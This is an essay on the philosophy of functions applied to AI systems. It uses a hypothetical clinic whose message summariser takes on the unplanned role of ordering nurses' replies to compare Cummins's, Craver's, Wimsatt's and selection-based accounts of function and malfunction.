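# How the functions of an AI system depend on where it is deployed, and how unintended roles are found

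## What it means to ask what an AI system is for

The function of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it is for, or what it contributes to something larger, such as a product, a workplace or a market. Philosophers have long argued about functions, mostly using organs such as hearts and kidneys as examples. Many AI products now run on general-purpose language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to continue a text. The old argument matters in practice for AI because one such model can do very different jobs depending on who deploys it and where.

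The same model can serve different functions in different organisations. A clinic might use it to mark which patients' messages are urgent, a court office to condense long filings for clerks, and a company to keep subscribers company by playing a character in a companion app. The model is identical in all three places, so none of these functions is a fact about the model alone. An engineer could say that in every case the model computes which piece of text is likely to come next, but that description does not explain what the clinic would lose if the model went down.

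### Function and the words around it

People often use words such as "behaviour" and "capability" interchangeably with "function". Behaviour is what a system outputs on a given occasion, as when the clinic's model marks a message about a rash as urgent. A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anything depends on it. The model in the companion app can probably write accounting software, though no subscriber has ever wanted it to. A capability also takes more evidence to establish than a behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

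A goal is a state of affairs that a system chooses its actions to bring about. The word fits AI agents, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that typically keep a memory from step to step and choose actions to pursue goals. A programming agent may have the goal of making a failing test pass, while its function in the company is to free two engineers for other work. A spam filter has a function but no goal in any ordinary sense.

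A system's intended purpose is the use its maker states for it, and legal duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on that statement. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a dispute over two airport face-recognition systems from the same vendor. They relied on the same underlying models and had passed the same tests, but one ran faster and cost far more per month. The authorities held that the extra speed made no difference to the intended use, since passengers stand in a queue anyway, while the vendor held that the faster system was a substantially different product. Both sides had the same documentation, so people can know what the maker has stated and still disagree about what a system is for where it is deployed.

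Mathematicians use "function" in yet another sense, to mean a rule that assigns an output to every input. A neural network is a function in this sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. The clinic and the companion app run the same f, but the model has a different purpose in each, so its purpose cannot be f.

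### The model, the product and the place

Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between an AI model and an AI system was vaguely defined. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the plan of computation that uses those numbers). An AI system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside and the configuration that joins the parts. Under these definitions, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places ahead of whatever the user types) is outside the model, as is a database from which the product fetches documents while it answers. Filters that screen the text going in and out are a mixed case, since some follow written rules and others contain trained parameters of their own.

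They also decline to define a model by a task such as prediction or recommendation, because such tasks may arise from the model together with the other parts of the system. They made that choice with regulation in mind, but it suits the clinic just as well, because "sorts messages by urgency" describes the clinic's whole product, including its prompt, better than it describes the model.

A criminal case in Shanghai depended on this border. AlienChat was a companion app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers had argued that the ability to write sexual text belonged to the model and that their app merely exposed it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court examined how the developers had changed the system prompt, set the safety constraints and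 designed the interaction. The developers may well have been right about the capability, but the dispute was over why the app produced such text regularly and at scale, and the court attributed that to the product.

The deployment is the setting in which a product is used, including its users, other software, rules and institutions. This setting can lead to changes in the product after the maker delivers it. In another of Ferrario's cases, a hospital emergency department uses a system that marks incoming patients as high or low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians believe it is not. Even two identical copies can play different roles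 if doctors follow the marks in one hospital and ignore them in another.

### Where a function might come from

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviews philosophers' accounts of what gives artifacts, the objects that people make to serve a purpose, their functions. The accounts identify three sources. A function may come from what a thing contributes to a capacity of its containing system, the larger whole it is part of, as Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. A spam filter, for example, contributes to the handling of email. A function may also come from the thing's history, as the effect for which people or natural selection picked it out or kept it. Or it may come from intentions, as the end for which people design, deploy or use the thing.

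An artifact's creator and its later users may see it differently and intend it for different purposes. For this reason, *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats law as a kind of artifact, adopts the theorist Ehrenberg's distinction between design function and use function. On some accounts, enough use can change what the artifact is properly for.

Any account of what a system is for also has to exclude some of its effects. The usual example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise that doctors can listen to. Biologists call the pumping its function, but not the noise. Similarly, a chatbot's servers warm the building they stand in, but nobody would say that the chatbot is for heating.

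### Parts inside the model

We can also ask what the parts of a model are for. Engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but they do not specify what it learns, so they do not know in advance what its parts do. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained model has learned and how it produces its behaviour. Some of this research only compares inputs with outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies the computations in between. One motive is safety. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere.

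Researchers call the parts of a neural network components. A neuron is a unit that takes in numbers and outputs one number. An attention head, in the transformer networks behind today's language models, carries information from some words of a text to others. A feature is a pattern of activity, often across many neurons, that goes with a recognisable concept such as refusal. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some task. The same neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and argue that understanding a part's role requires determining what it contributes to larger behaviour.

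The basic experiment on a component is ablation, which means switching it off or replacing it to see what changes. A researcher runs the network on a set of inputs and scores its answers, then runs it on the same inputs while overwriting the output of one component, and compares the scores. The new value may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its output on some other input. The choice matters because a component that normally outputs numbers around five may never have output zero, so setting it to zero can give the rest of the network an input it never received in training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns for this reason that setting components to zero can introduce disruptions of its own.

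*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a small network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Using zero ablation and several other tools, the researchers traced the classification to a circuit of six of the network's sixteen attention heads.

Such a result is weaker evidence about the six than one might hope. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an ablation can establish that a component matters without establishing which operation it performs. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can also partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Neuroscientists know the difficulty from zebra finches. Silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region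 recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song was poor evidence of what the region itself did.

### A clinic with 200 messages a day

Whole AI systems raise the same difficulties, which can be seen without a laboratory. In a hypothetical example, a clinic gets 200 messages a day from its patients, and its nurses answer them in order of arrival. To save reading time, the clinic buys a language model that writes a two-line summary of each message. Within a month, the nurses are answering messages in order of how urgent they seem from the summaries. A message whose summary mentions chest pain gets a reply before one whose summary mentions a form to sign, whichever came first. Nobody planned this change. The vendor sold the model and the manager bought it as a summariser, and no nurse remembers deciding to use it to order the replies.

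The clinic is invented, but its circumstances are ordinary. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, the Covid-19 pandemic increased patient messaging in the United States by 157 percent, and the higher rate has persisted. Nurses often handle these messages. In the cancer clinic that *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes, physicians were not responsible for checking them, and the department created a nursing post, "in-basket management", to read, triage and answer them.

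The order of messages in such an inbox matters because some of them are hazardous. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, had physicians review 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The physicians found a hazard in 165 of them, about 8 percent. At that rate the invented clinic would receive about sixteen hazardous messages a day, though probably fewer, since the researchers left out purely administrative messages. They also tested how well software could spot the hazards, including the general models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nothing they tried was accurate enough to work without a physician. The best-balanced single tool caught 59 percent of the hazards and correctly passed 59 percent of the harmless messages. The general models had instructions written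 with safety in mind, whereas the clinic's summariser is instructed to be brief. A newer model might do better, but nobody has tested the summariser at spotting hazards, because that is not officially its job.

Has the system acquired the function of ordering the queue? The parameters, the prompt, the contract and the kind of text it produces have not changed since the day of purchase, but the order of the nurses' work now depends on that text. Somebody could object that the nurses still do the ordering and merely read faster. The answer depends on what makes a claim about function true: the present dependence, the reason the clinic keeps paying for the product, or what anybody intended. It also depends on whose judgement the claim rests on, since the vendor, the nurses and an outside evaluator may each describe the clinic's work differently. In a real workplace, where nobody has written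 the story down in advance, how does anyone discover that a system has taken on a role nobody gave it?

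## Functions as contributions to a larger system

Cummins (1975) gave the standard statement of the idea that what a thing is for is settled by what depends on it now. In *Functional Analysis*, a paper about hearts, kidneys and factory lines, he argued that a thing's function is what it does that helps explain how a larger system does something. If he is right, the vendor's plans and the manager's reasons for signing the contract don't determine the summariser's function in the clinic. To know whether the summariser orders the queue, someone has to find out how messages get answered now.

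### Two assumptions that Cummins rejected

Cummins thought that two assumptions had crippled earlier accounts of functions, and he found both in nearly everything philosophers had written on the subject since Carl Hempel's 1959 essay. The first is that scientists mention a thing's function to explain why the thing is there, so that vertebrates have hearts because hearts pump blood. The second is that to perform a function is to have effects that contribute to some activity or condition of the larger system.

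The need for circulation doesn't fully explain why hearts are there, because an artificial pump can also keep blood moving. It explains at most why there is some kind of pump. Similarly, a left kidney isn't necessary while the right one works, though its function is clear. Cummins thought there was a deeper problem, which is that what the heart does is not among the causes of its being there. On his view, citing the heart's function to explain its presence is like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow.

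Things that people make are an exception. If someone asks why a sundial has a rod, "it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer, because it gives the reason someone put the rod there. In Cummins's variation, the "rod" is a lump of stone that fell onto an old mosaic when the building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Its function is now to show the time, though nobody put it there to do that. The clinic's summariser is like the ordinary sundial in that its purpose explains why it is there: a manager bought it to save reading time. But its effect on the order of replies is more like the fallen stone's.

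Cummins objects that the other assumption excludes nothing, because any effect helps to maintain some condition. The heartbeat, for instance, prevents silence in the circulatory system, and having an appendix keeps a person vulnerable to appendicitis. Philosophers therefore had to say which conditions count. Hempel chose "proper working order", but a thing is in working order when it can perform its functions, so this definition relies on the word it is meant to explain. Health and survival also fail as criteria. In certain salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the fish, and adrenalin helps overweight people shed harmful fat, although that is not its function. Survival of the species is a better criterion, but biologists would still say that a pigeon's wings are for flying even if flying stopped benefiting pigeons.

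Cummins concluded that no list of approved effects would work. He looked instead at the kind of explanation in which people mention functions.

### Taking a capacity apart

Some objects rise when released under water. Archimedes' principle, which holds for anything in water, explains this by the fact that they weigh less than the water they displace. The explanation doesn't refer to functions. Cummins calls this approach the subsumption strategy because it brings the case under a general law.

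Cummins's analytical strategy breaks a capacity into simpler capacities and shows how exercising them in a suitably organised way amounts to exercising the whole. His example is an assembly line. Each worker or machine has one task, and the line can make its product because the product results when they all do their tasks in a certain organised way. Cummins calls the tasks "programmed", by which he means only that somebody could write their organisation down as a program or flow chart. A worker on the line can do plenty of other things, such as whistle or speak Spanish, but her function there is what she does that we have to mention to explain how the line makes its product.

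The definition generalises this. On Cummins's account, x functions as a φ in s, relative to an analytical account A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if two conditions hold:

- x can φ in s;
- A explains, appropriately and adequately, how s is able to ψ, and relies in part on x's capacity to φ in s.

Here s is the containing system and x is the part whose function is in question. The part can do φ (phi), and the whole system can do ψ (psi). A is the explanation that connects the two, and can be thought of as the flow chart. If x is the heart, then s is the circulatory system, φ is pumping, ψ is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body, and A is the account of circulation in any physiology textbook.

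In everyday speech people leave most of this out. According to Cummins, "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification because everybody has circulation in mind. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds false because hardly anyone has in mind a system that depends on the noise to work. The words "appropriately and adequately" are vague, and much of the later dispute is about what they exclude.

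### Two functions of one summariser

In the invented clinic, the containing system is the message service, and the part is the summariser. The service also includes the inbox, the nurses and their habits. The schema can be filled in two ways, depending on which of the clinic's capacities we want to explain.

| | Saving reading time | Answering urgent messages first |
|---|---|---|
| **ψ** (what the message service can do) | Get through 200 messages with less reading | Reply to urgent messages before routine ones, whichever came first |
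| **φ** (what the summariser can do) | Cut each message to two lines | Carry signs of urgency into two lines that a nurse can take in at a glance |
| **A** (how the one helps to explain the other) | The patient writes at length; the summariser shortens the message; the nurse reads the short version and opens the full text only when something is missing | The summariser keeps the complaint and drops the rest; the inbox lists the summaries together; the nurse compares them, picks the most alarming and answers it ahead of older ones |

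Both columns can be true of the same tool at the same time, but they depend on different features of its output. A summary that leaves out the chest pain is just as short as one that includes it, so it saves as much reading but doesn't help bring the message forward. The clinic could lose one function and keep the other without anyone noticing a change in how the summaries look.

Under the schema, the nurses and the summariser each have a function in ordering the messages, much as two workers do on an assembly line. The nurses compare the messages and choose among them, so one could object that they do the ordering and the summaries only help them read faster. But the definition requires only that the explanation rely *in part* on what the summariser does. Without the summaries, a nurse would have to open 200 messages to find the one about chest pain, and would probably go back to taking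 them in order of arrival.

The urgency column includes a claim that could be checked and found false. If the summaries drop the alarming detail from half of the hazardous messages, the message service cannot, in general, answer urgent messages first. It can only prioritise messages whose summaries look urgent, so we have to narrow the function we give the summariser. Under Cummins's definition, a thing has only the functions it is able to perform. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (Conley, 2023) reports that nearly all philosophers in this debate therefore think the definition leaves no room for malfunction, a view the paper disputes.

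It is not unusual for one thing to have two functions. Cummins points out that an assembly line may make several products, and that a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one of them and still be her function with respect to another. On a line that makes both carts and sledges, for example, the woman who fits the wheels contributes nothing to the sledges. What she is for depends on which product is meant, just as what the summariser is for depends on which larger system is meant.

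In a footnote, Cummins explains why he leaves the intentions of designers and users out of his account. He grants that people often identify a thing's function with its standard use or with what its designer wanted it to do. But scientists studying a brain cannot rely on that, nor can archaeologists who have dug up an unfamiliar device. He adds that the real and intended functions of social institutions and complex computers are quite likely to differ. This applies to the clinic's summariser, which is a complex computer used inside a social institution.

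### A place in a mechanism

Cummins's account depends heavily on the word "programmed", but he says little about it beyond the flow chart. In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) tried to fill this gap. He restricts the containing system to mechanisms, which he defines as things and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from certain starting conditions to certain end conditions. Stating a part's role then means describing its place in that organisation, including what it acts on, where it is and when it acts. The heart, for example, has to lie between the right blood vessels, be the right size for them, and beat at a rate that keeps the pressure within bounds.

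Place and timing matter in the clinic too. Suppose a software update hides each summary until a nurse has opened its message. The summariser still writes the same two lines, and nurses still save some reading because they can stop after the summary. But they can no longer look down a column of summaries and spot one that mentions chest pain, so the tool is no longer part of the explanation of how urgent messages get answered first. A flow chart with one box marked "summarise" and another marked "prioritise" might look the same before and after the update. Craver criticises box-and-arrow diagrams for this sort of sketchiness, since they often do not show how a part could fill its role.

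Craver also noticed an ambiguity in Cummins. When we say that the heart's function is to pump, we could mean either what the heart does or the contribution for which we single out that activity. Craver lists several descriptions of the heart's work: it contracts, expels blood, pumps blood through the circulatory system, and distributes oxygen and calories to the body. The heart can contract alone, at least for a while, but each of the other descriptions includes more of what lies outside it. Craver calls the description of contraction "isolated" and the rest "contextual", and thinks that a full account of a part's role needs both kinds. For example, a person may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

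An isolated description of the summariser says that it returns a short text when given a long one. An evaluator can confirm this with a file of sample messages, without visiting the clinic. The summariser also helps nurses reach urgent messages first, but this is a contextual description, which sample messages alone cannot establish because it depends partly on the inbox and the nurses.

Craver's third kind of description, "constitutive", identifies the smaller mechanism inside a part that produces its activity. In the heart this is the muscle fibres and their contractions, and in a language model it would be attention heads and other components. The three descriptions are perspectives that can be taken at any level of a hierarchy. An attention head has a contextual role in the model, just as the model has one in the message service. The message service may in turn have a role in a regional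 health system, perhaps by keeping some patients out of the emergency department. What the summariser contributes therefore depends on which containing system is being considered.

### Making the context explicit

The software update changed the system itself. A part's function can also change when the system stays as it is and only the surroundings differ. William Wimsatt had proposed a form of words that allows for this in 1972, three years before Cummins's paper, and restated it in an article in the journal *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). In slightly simplified form it runs: according to theory T, when item i in system S and environment E does B, the function of its doing so, relative to purpose P, is to bring about C. Wimsatt also writes this as an equation,

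F[B(i), S, E, P, T] = to do C,

where F is a function in the mathematician's sense. Once we fix everything inside the brackets, at most one consequence C should come out. Wimsatt goes on to argue that this last claim does not hold in general, but he keeps it as a working rule, because it forces an investigator who finds two consequences to look for a difference in the conditions.

His example is the capillaries near the surface of a mammal's body, which belong to two systems. In the circulatory system, they let food and oxygen pass to the cells and take waste away. In the system that regulates temperature, they widen or narrow to change how fast the body exchanges heat with the air. They contribute to temperature regulation when the surroundings are much hotter or colder than the animal, so the environment needs its own variable.

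The clinic's environment includes the number of messages it receives. On a day with 200 messages, the order of replies matters because the last person may wait until evening. On a public holiday with ten messages, a nurse might answer all of them within the hour, so the order makes almost no difference, even though the summariser, the inbox and the nurse's habits are unchanged. An evaluator who visited only on the holiday could honestly report that the summariser has no role in getting help to urgent cases.

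Wimsatt reserved the word "function" for effects that natural selection favours, or for something analogous outside biology, so his formulation does not commit anyone to Cummins's account. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, adopts a similar formulation for parts of the brain and stays neutral on what makes something a function. In Barack's version, a part's activity has a function in a system, in a context and for a goal. The context includes the system, its environment and the part's immediate surroundings.

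An experiment on rats shows why a statement of something's function has to include the context. Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge disrupted signals at sites in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, and put the animals either in quiet, home-like surroundings or in noisy ones with Iggy Pop playing. At many sites in the middle of the region, the disruption made the rats eat or drink in quiet surroundings and react fearfully in noisy ones. Saying that such a site has the function of producing desire and also that of producing dread seems contradictory unless we specify the surroundings for each.

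Barack also separates having a function from performing it. A piston compresses fuel and air while a vehicle speeds up, and it can slow the vehicle by compressing air alone. While the vehicle speeds up, the piston still has its braking function but is not performing it. Similarly, on a Sunday night, when no nurse is at the desk, the summariser keeps its weekday role in the ordering of replies. The update that hid the summaries, however, left the tool unable to play that role on any day. Barack uses "function-context" for the conditions under which we ask what a part does, such as whether it is Sunday or Monday, and "part-context" for the arrangements that enable the part to do it. When someone logs a change in what an AI tool contributes, it helps to record which context changed, because only a change in part-context takes the function away.

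### Does everything get a function?

An obvious objection to Cummins's account is that it counts too many effects as functions, since any effect can figure in an explanation of something. Ruth Millikan objected in 1989 that, on this account, rain clouds have the function of watering crops. Cummins raised a similar case himself. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise. The noise can have various tempos because the heart can beat at various rates. This looks like an analysis of a capacity of the whole into capacities of the parts, so the account seems to imply that producing a throbbing sound is a function of the heart.

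The answer can be yes in special settings. If a doctor uses the sound for diagnosis, the heart's noise-making has a place in the explanation of how the doctor detects a faulty valve, and Craver is content to speak of a role there. But Cummins did not think that his little story about circulatory noise should earn the heart a function. He gives three measures of how interesting an analysis is:

- how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity of the whole;
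- how different in type they are from it;
- how much organisation it takes to get from the parts to the whole.

The measures tend to rise and fall together, because the more a whole's abilities differ from those of its parts, the more organisation is needed to produce them. A computer's parts do little more than store ones and zeros, yet the whole can solve problems in logic, so that analysis scores highly on every measure. Circulatory noise is just small sounds adding up to a bigger one, and their organisation contributes almost nothing. Cummins calls talk of functions in such a case "comparatively strained and pointless".

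A server farm that warms its room scores close to zero on all three measures. Suppose the room holds 200 servers and each turns 500 watts of electricity into heat. Together they put 100 kilowatts into the room, which fully explains its warmth. The parts and the whole both give off heat, so what they do doesn't differ in type. What the whole does is also no more sophisticated, since it only produces more heat. The only organisation is that the servers share a room.

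Craver thought the measures were only symptoms of a good analysis, partly because Cummins never says what it is to be "different in type" or "less sophisticated". He borrowed a sharper test from Wimsatt, which identifies properties that are mere sums. A property of a whole is a mere sum if it stays the same when someone swaps or rearranges the parts, changes only in amount when someone adds or removes some, and survives when someone takes the whole apart and reassembles it. The parts must also neither help nor hinder one another in producing it. The volume of a glass of gin passes on every point. The circulation of the blood does not, because a kidney cannot stand in for a heart. The room's heat is like the gin. If a technician swaps two servers nothing changes, and if she removes one the room gets half a kilowatt less. (Servers in an overheated room may slow themselves down, so they do affect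 one another slightly, but not in any way that matters to the explanation.)

If the operator piped the servers' heat to a block of flats, using exchangers, pumps and software that moves computing jobs into the cold hours of the morning, the servers would be part of a heating system. An engineer could not explain how the flats stay warm at six o'clock without describing what the servers do and when. It would be natural to say that the servers function as boilers because of this new organisation, even though they give off the same heat as before.

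By Cummins's measures, the summariser's unplanned role in the clinic, ordering replies, is more interesting than its official function, saving reading time. Saving reading time scores rather low because it requires only that the summary come before the reading, after which the savings add up message by message. Ordering replies takes more organisation, since it needs summaries side by side, a nurse who compares them and a habit of departing from the order of arrival. It also differs more in type from anything the summariser does, because shortening a text is not much like setting priorities. Cummins's measures concern how much an explanation teaches us, not whether a function is official or good.

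That is also where they fail to answer the most serious version of the objection, which Garson (2013) raises about disease in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*. In myasthenia gravis, the immune system disrupts acetylcholine receptors in the muscles and causes paralysis. Those receptors are for contracting muscles. But Garson argues that if a group of researchers takes an interest in the disease, an account like Cummins's entitles them to say that causing paralysis is a function of the receptor.

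One could reply that Cummins's definition asks for an explanation that relies on something the receptor can do, while the paralysis is explained mostly by something the receptor can no longer do. Another of Garson's cases is harder to answer. Hostile aliens decide to wipe out humanity by surrounding the earth with a toxic gas that the lungs absorb and pass into the blood. Their plan depends on a real capacity of the lungs, so relative to the aliens' interests, a function of human lungs would be to put poison into the bloodstream. Garson finds this absurd, since somebody else's plans for the lungs do not change their function.

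Cummins's three measures can explain, as Garson notes, why a dropped vase does not have the function of falling to the ground, but they cannot explain why an embryo's neural tube does not have the function of producing anencephaly. The neural tube develops into the brain and spinal cord, and anencephaly is a devastating defect of that development. Disease processes can be as complex as anything in a healthy body, and Craver says that heart disease has mechanisms at several levels. A defender of Cummins might answer that medical researchers choose to explain healthy capacities because they want people to be well. Garson responds that pest toxicologists want pests to die, yet their journals do not describe the pests' bodies as mechanisms for absorbing poison.

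How much this matters depends on what the word "function" is used for. Suppose some of the clinic's patients discover that mentioning chest pain gets them a quick reply, and start mentioning it whether they have it or not. Relative to their ability to jump the queue, the summariser functions as a way of getting to the front. This sounds nearly as perverse as the aliens' view of the lungs. Anyone responsible for the clinic would still want to know about it, and would want it described in the same terms as the tool's respectable uses, even if the vendor protested that the tool is not for that. An account that admits such cases is therefore useful to an evaluator who is looking for whatever has come to depend on a system, including harmful dependence.

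An answer in degrees is therefore enough for the heat of the servers and the noise of the heart, where nobody needs a sharp line. Cummins admits that he has none to offer: "This may be philosophically disappointing, but there is no help for it." An answer in degrees is less satisfactory for a regulator, who may have to say yes or no, and it cannot separate proper uses from abuses, because both can score highly. On Cummins's account, that distinction has to come from the choice of ψ, and the definition does not specify which ψ to choose.

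Some philosophers accept this consequence. Marcel Weber argues that the world contains far more functions than people usually recognise, and that only some of them are scientifically interesting. Others keep Cummins's definition but add a restriction. Conley mentions proposals to count only contributions to survival and reproduction, or only contributions to an independently defined goal. The first restriction is of little use for software. The second would suit the clinic better, but somebody would have to say whether the goal was the manager's or the nurses'.

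*Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) proposes a different restriction, that an item's function is roughly a typical way that items of its type contribute to a system containing them. This would exclude the alien example, since lungs do not typically deliver poison. It would also make the clinic's case depend on how other clinics use such summarisers. If most use them only to save reading time, then ordering the replies is not a function of this clinic's summariser, even though the nurses rely on that ordering every morning.

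## What separates working badly from working differently

Suppose the vendor of the clinic's summariser replaces the model, and the new version leaves chest pain out of every summary. On Cummins's definition, a part has only the functions it is able to perform. The new version can't carry signs of urgency into the two lines, so that is no longer its function, and it can't be failing at it. The nurses would say that the tool had stopped working properly, but on this definition they would be wrong, and could say only that it now does something different.

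This is the malfunction objection to the idea that a thing's function is what it currently contributes. Much of its support comes from ordinary medicine. A heart in cardiac arrest pumps nothing, but doctors still regard pumping as its function and say that the heart is failing. To say so, they need a standard that still applies after the pumping stops.

A record of what changed doesn't provide such a standard. If the next update cut each summary from two lines to one, the tool would again work differently, and some nurses might prefer it. An evaluator who compares versions will find this change and the earlier one, but the comparison doesn't show which is a fault and which is a new style.

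Followers of Cummins can account for some failures. During a network outage, the summariser keeps its capacity but can't exercise it, so in Barack's terms it has its function without performing it. They can also assign functions to types of thing, so that a diseased heart is for pumping because hearts typically pump. But hearts mostly fail one at a time, whereas the vendor can replace every copy of the summariser overnight. If the new version left out chest pain, the typical copy would leave it out too, so the omission would no longer count as a fault, even though it affected every clinic.

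### The job a thing was selected for

The past may provide a lasting standard, because no later failure can change it. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Cummins rejected this kind of explanation two years later, arguing that what a heart does is not among the causes of its being there. Defenders of selection reply that he considered each heart in isolation. A person has a heart partly because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept her ancestors alive long enough to have children.

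Wright's formula is too broad on its own. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but breathes the escaping gas and passes out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the break, so under Wright's formula the break's function is to release gas.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory avoids this result by requiring a lineage. Roughly, a thing has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and their doing F helps to explain why it exists. The break in the hose is not a copy of anything. Sperm are such copies, and their function is to fertilise an egg, although nearly all of them fail. So the theory allows for malfunction even where failure is the normal outcome. But it doesn't require the function to benefit anybody. If a software bug survived from version to version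 because it crashed the error-reporting program, crashing that program would seem to be its proper function.

### Training in place of evolution

Philosophers who apply this idea to AI put training in the place of natural selection. Most of them want to know what a model's internal states represent, but that also requires a standard for error. A state can represent flies only if it can be wrong about them, and it can be wrong only if it is supposed to do something. In the conference talk *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Iwan Williams attributes this approach to Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein. ("Metasemantics" is the study of what gives words or internal states their content.) On their view, if training selected an internal state because it carried information about something outside the model, the state has the function of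 representing that thing.

Williams now argues against the approach but earlier worked it out in some detail. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who describes three processes that can settle what counts as success for a behaviour: natural selection, the behaviour's contribution to the survival of the system that shows it, and learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at little black flying things. The habit lasted because those things were usually flies and therefore nutritious, not because they were black. A frog that catches a black speck of something else has failed, even though it behaved as frogs normally do.

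For language models, the relevant process is learning from feedback. Engineers first train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in existing text. The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty. Williams argues that this process stabilises a disposition to continue texts in probable ways. It favours true continuations only because people often write true things.

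Williams tests the idea on a model that answers questions about capital cities. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads, and most people still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", as does the model. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, its penalty on a typical text is about 0.1. A model that had learned the truth and gave "Warsaw" a probability of only 0.01 would receive a penalty of about 4.6 on the same text, and further training would push it back towards the error. "Warsaw" is therefore still a success by the standard of this training, although a travel agency using the model to answer customers' questions would consider it a mistake.

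The two standards can also conflict while the facts stay the same. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for text in the style of someone who knows little geography. A model might compute the right capital and then switch to a wrong one because a wrong answer is the more likely continuation. The wrong answer is a good prediction of the text, but it is useless to the travel agency.

Many models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its scores are used to train the model. The reviewers may look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In this stage, the meaning of an answer, and not just its probability, helps change the model's parameters. Williams concludes that such a model can acquire the task of answering truthfully, so that its "Warsaw"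 would be a failure by the standard of its own training.

That narrows the gap between training and use, though reviewers who had missed the news about Kraków would still reward the wrong answer. It also doesn't settle the clinic's case, because the model's training may have contained no patients' messages and no nurses. Millikan's theory can cover new tasks. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, so a particular pattern of brown has the derived function of matching a particular branch, even if no chameleon has sat on such a branch before. If training selected the summariser's model for following instructions, the clinic's prompt could similarly give it the function of writing two-line summaries. But the prompt contains no instruction about the order of replies, so there is still no standard for that order.

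There is also a dispute about whether training is the right kind of process. Coelho Mollo, who defended the approach with Millière, is more guarded in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). Current AI systems don't undergo natural selection, and Coelho Mollo finds it unclear whether their training counts as genuine learning, or at least as the kind that can give a state the function of representing something. Even if it does, someone would still have to show that training selected states for tracking the world rather than people's descriptions of it. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) goes further. Theories that derive content from selection became credible through their application to animals without language, whose lineages survived by feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu argues that these theories lose their explanatory force when the selection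 is for adequate language.

These doubts apply more to representation than to malfunction. Even if training selected only for plausible sentences, a part that usually makes verbs agree with their subjects but doesn't in long sentences would still be failing by a standard that its training history supplies. The critics question whether such a history could ever make "Warsaw" an error about Poland.

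Another worry is that history may not be necessary. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a system with the same causal organisation as a human thinker but no evolutionary past. On Shea's view, its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. That answer fits an animal better than a language model whose parameters stay fixed after delivery. If a freak accident produced an exact copy of the summariser's parameters, the copy would never learn anything, yet the clinic could install it and soon find fault with its summaries.

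### Parts that no engineer had in mind

The complaint about the accidental copy would make sense because the clinic bought a summariser. People usually expect an artifact to do what somebody meant it to do, and *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* traces philosophers' interest in artifact functions partly to this connection with human intentions. Intentions also set a standard that doesn't depend on lineage, so the first aeroplane to crash on take-off had failed to fly even though it had no ancestors that flew.

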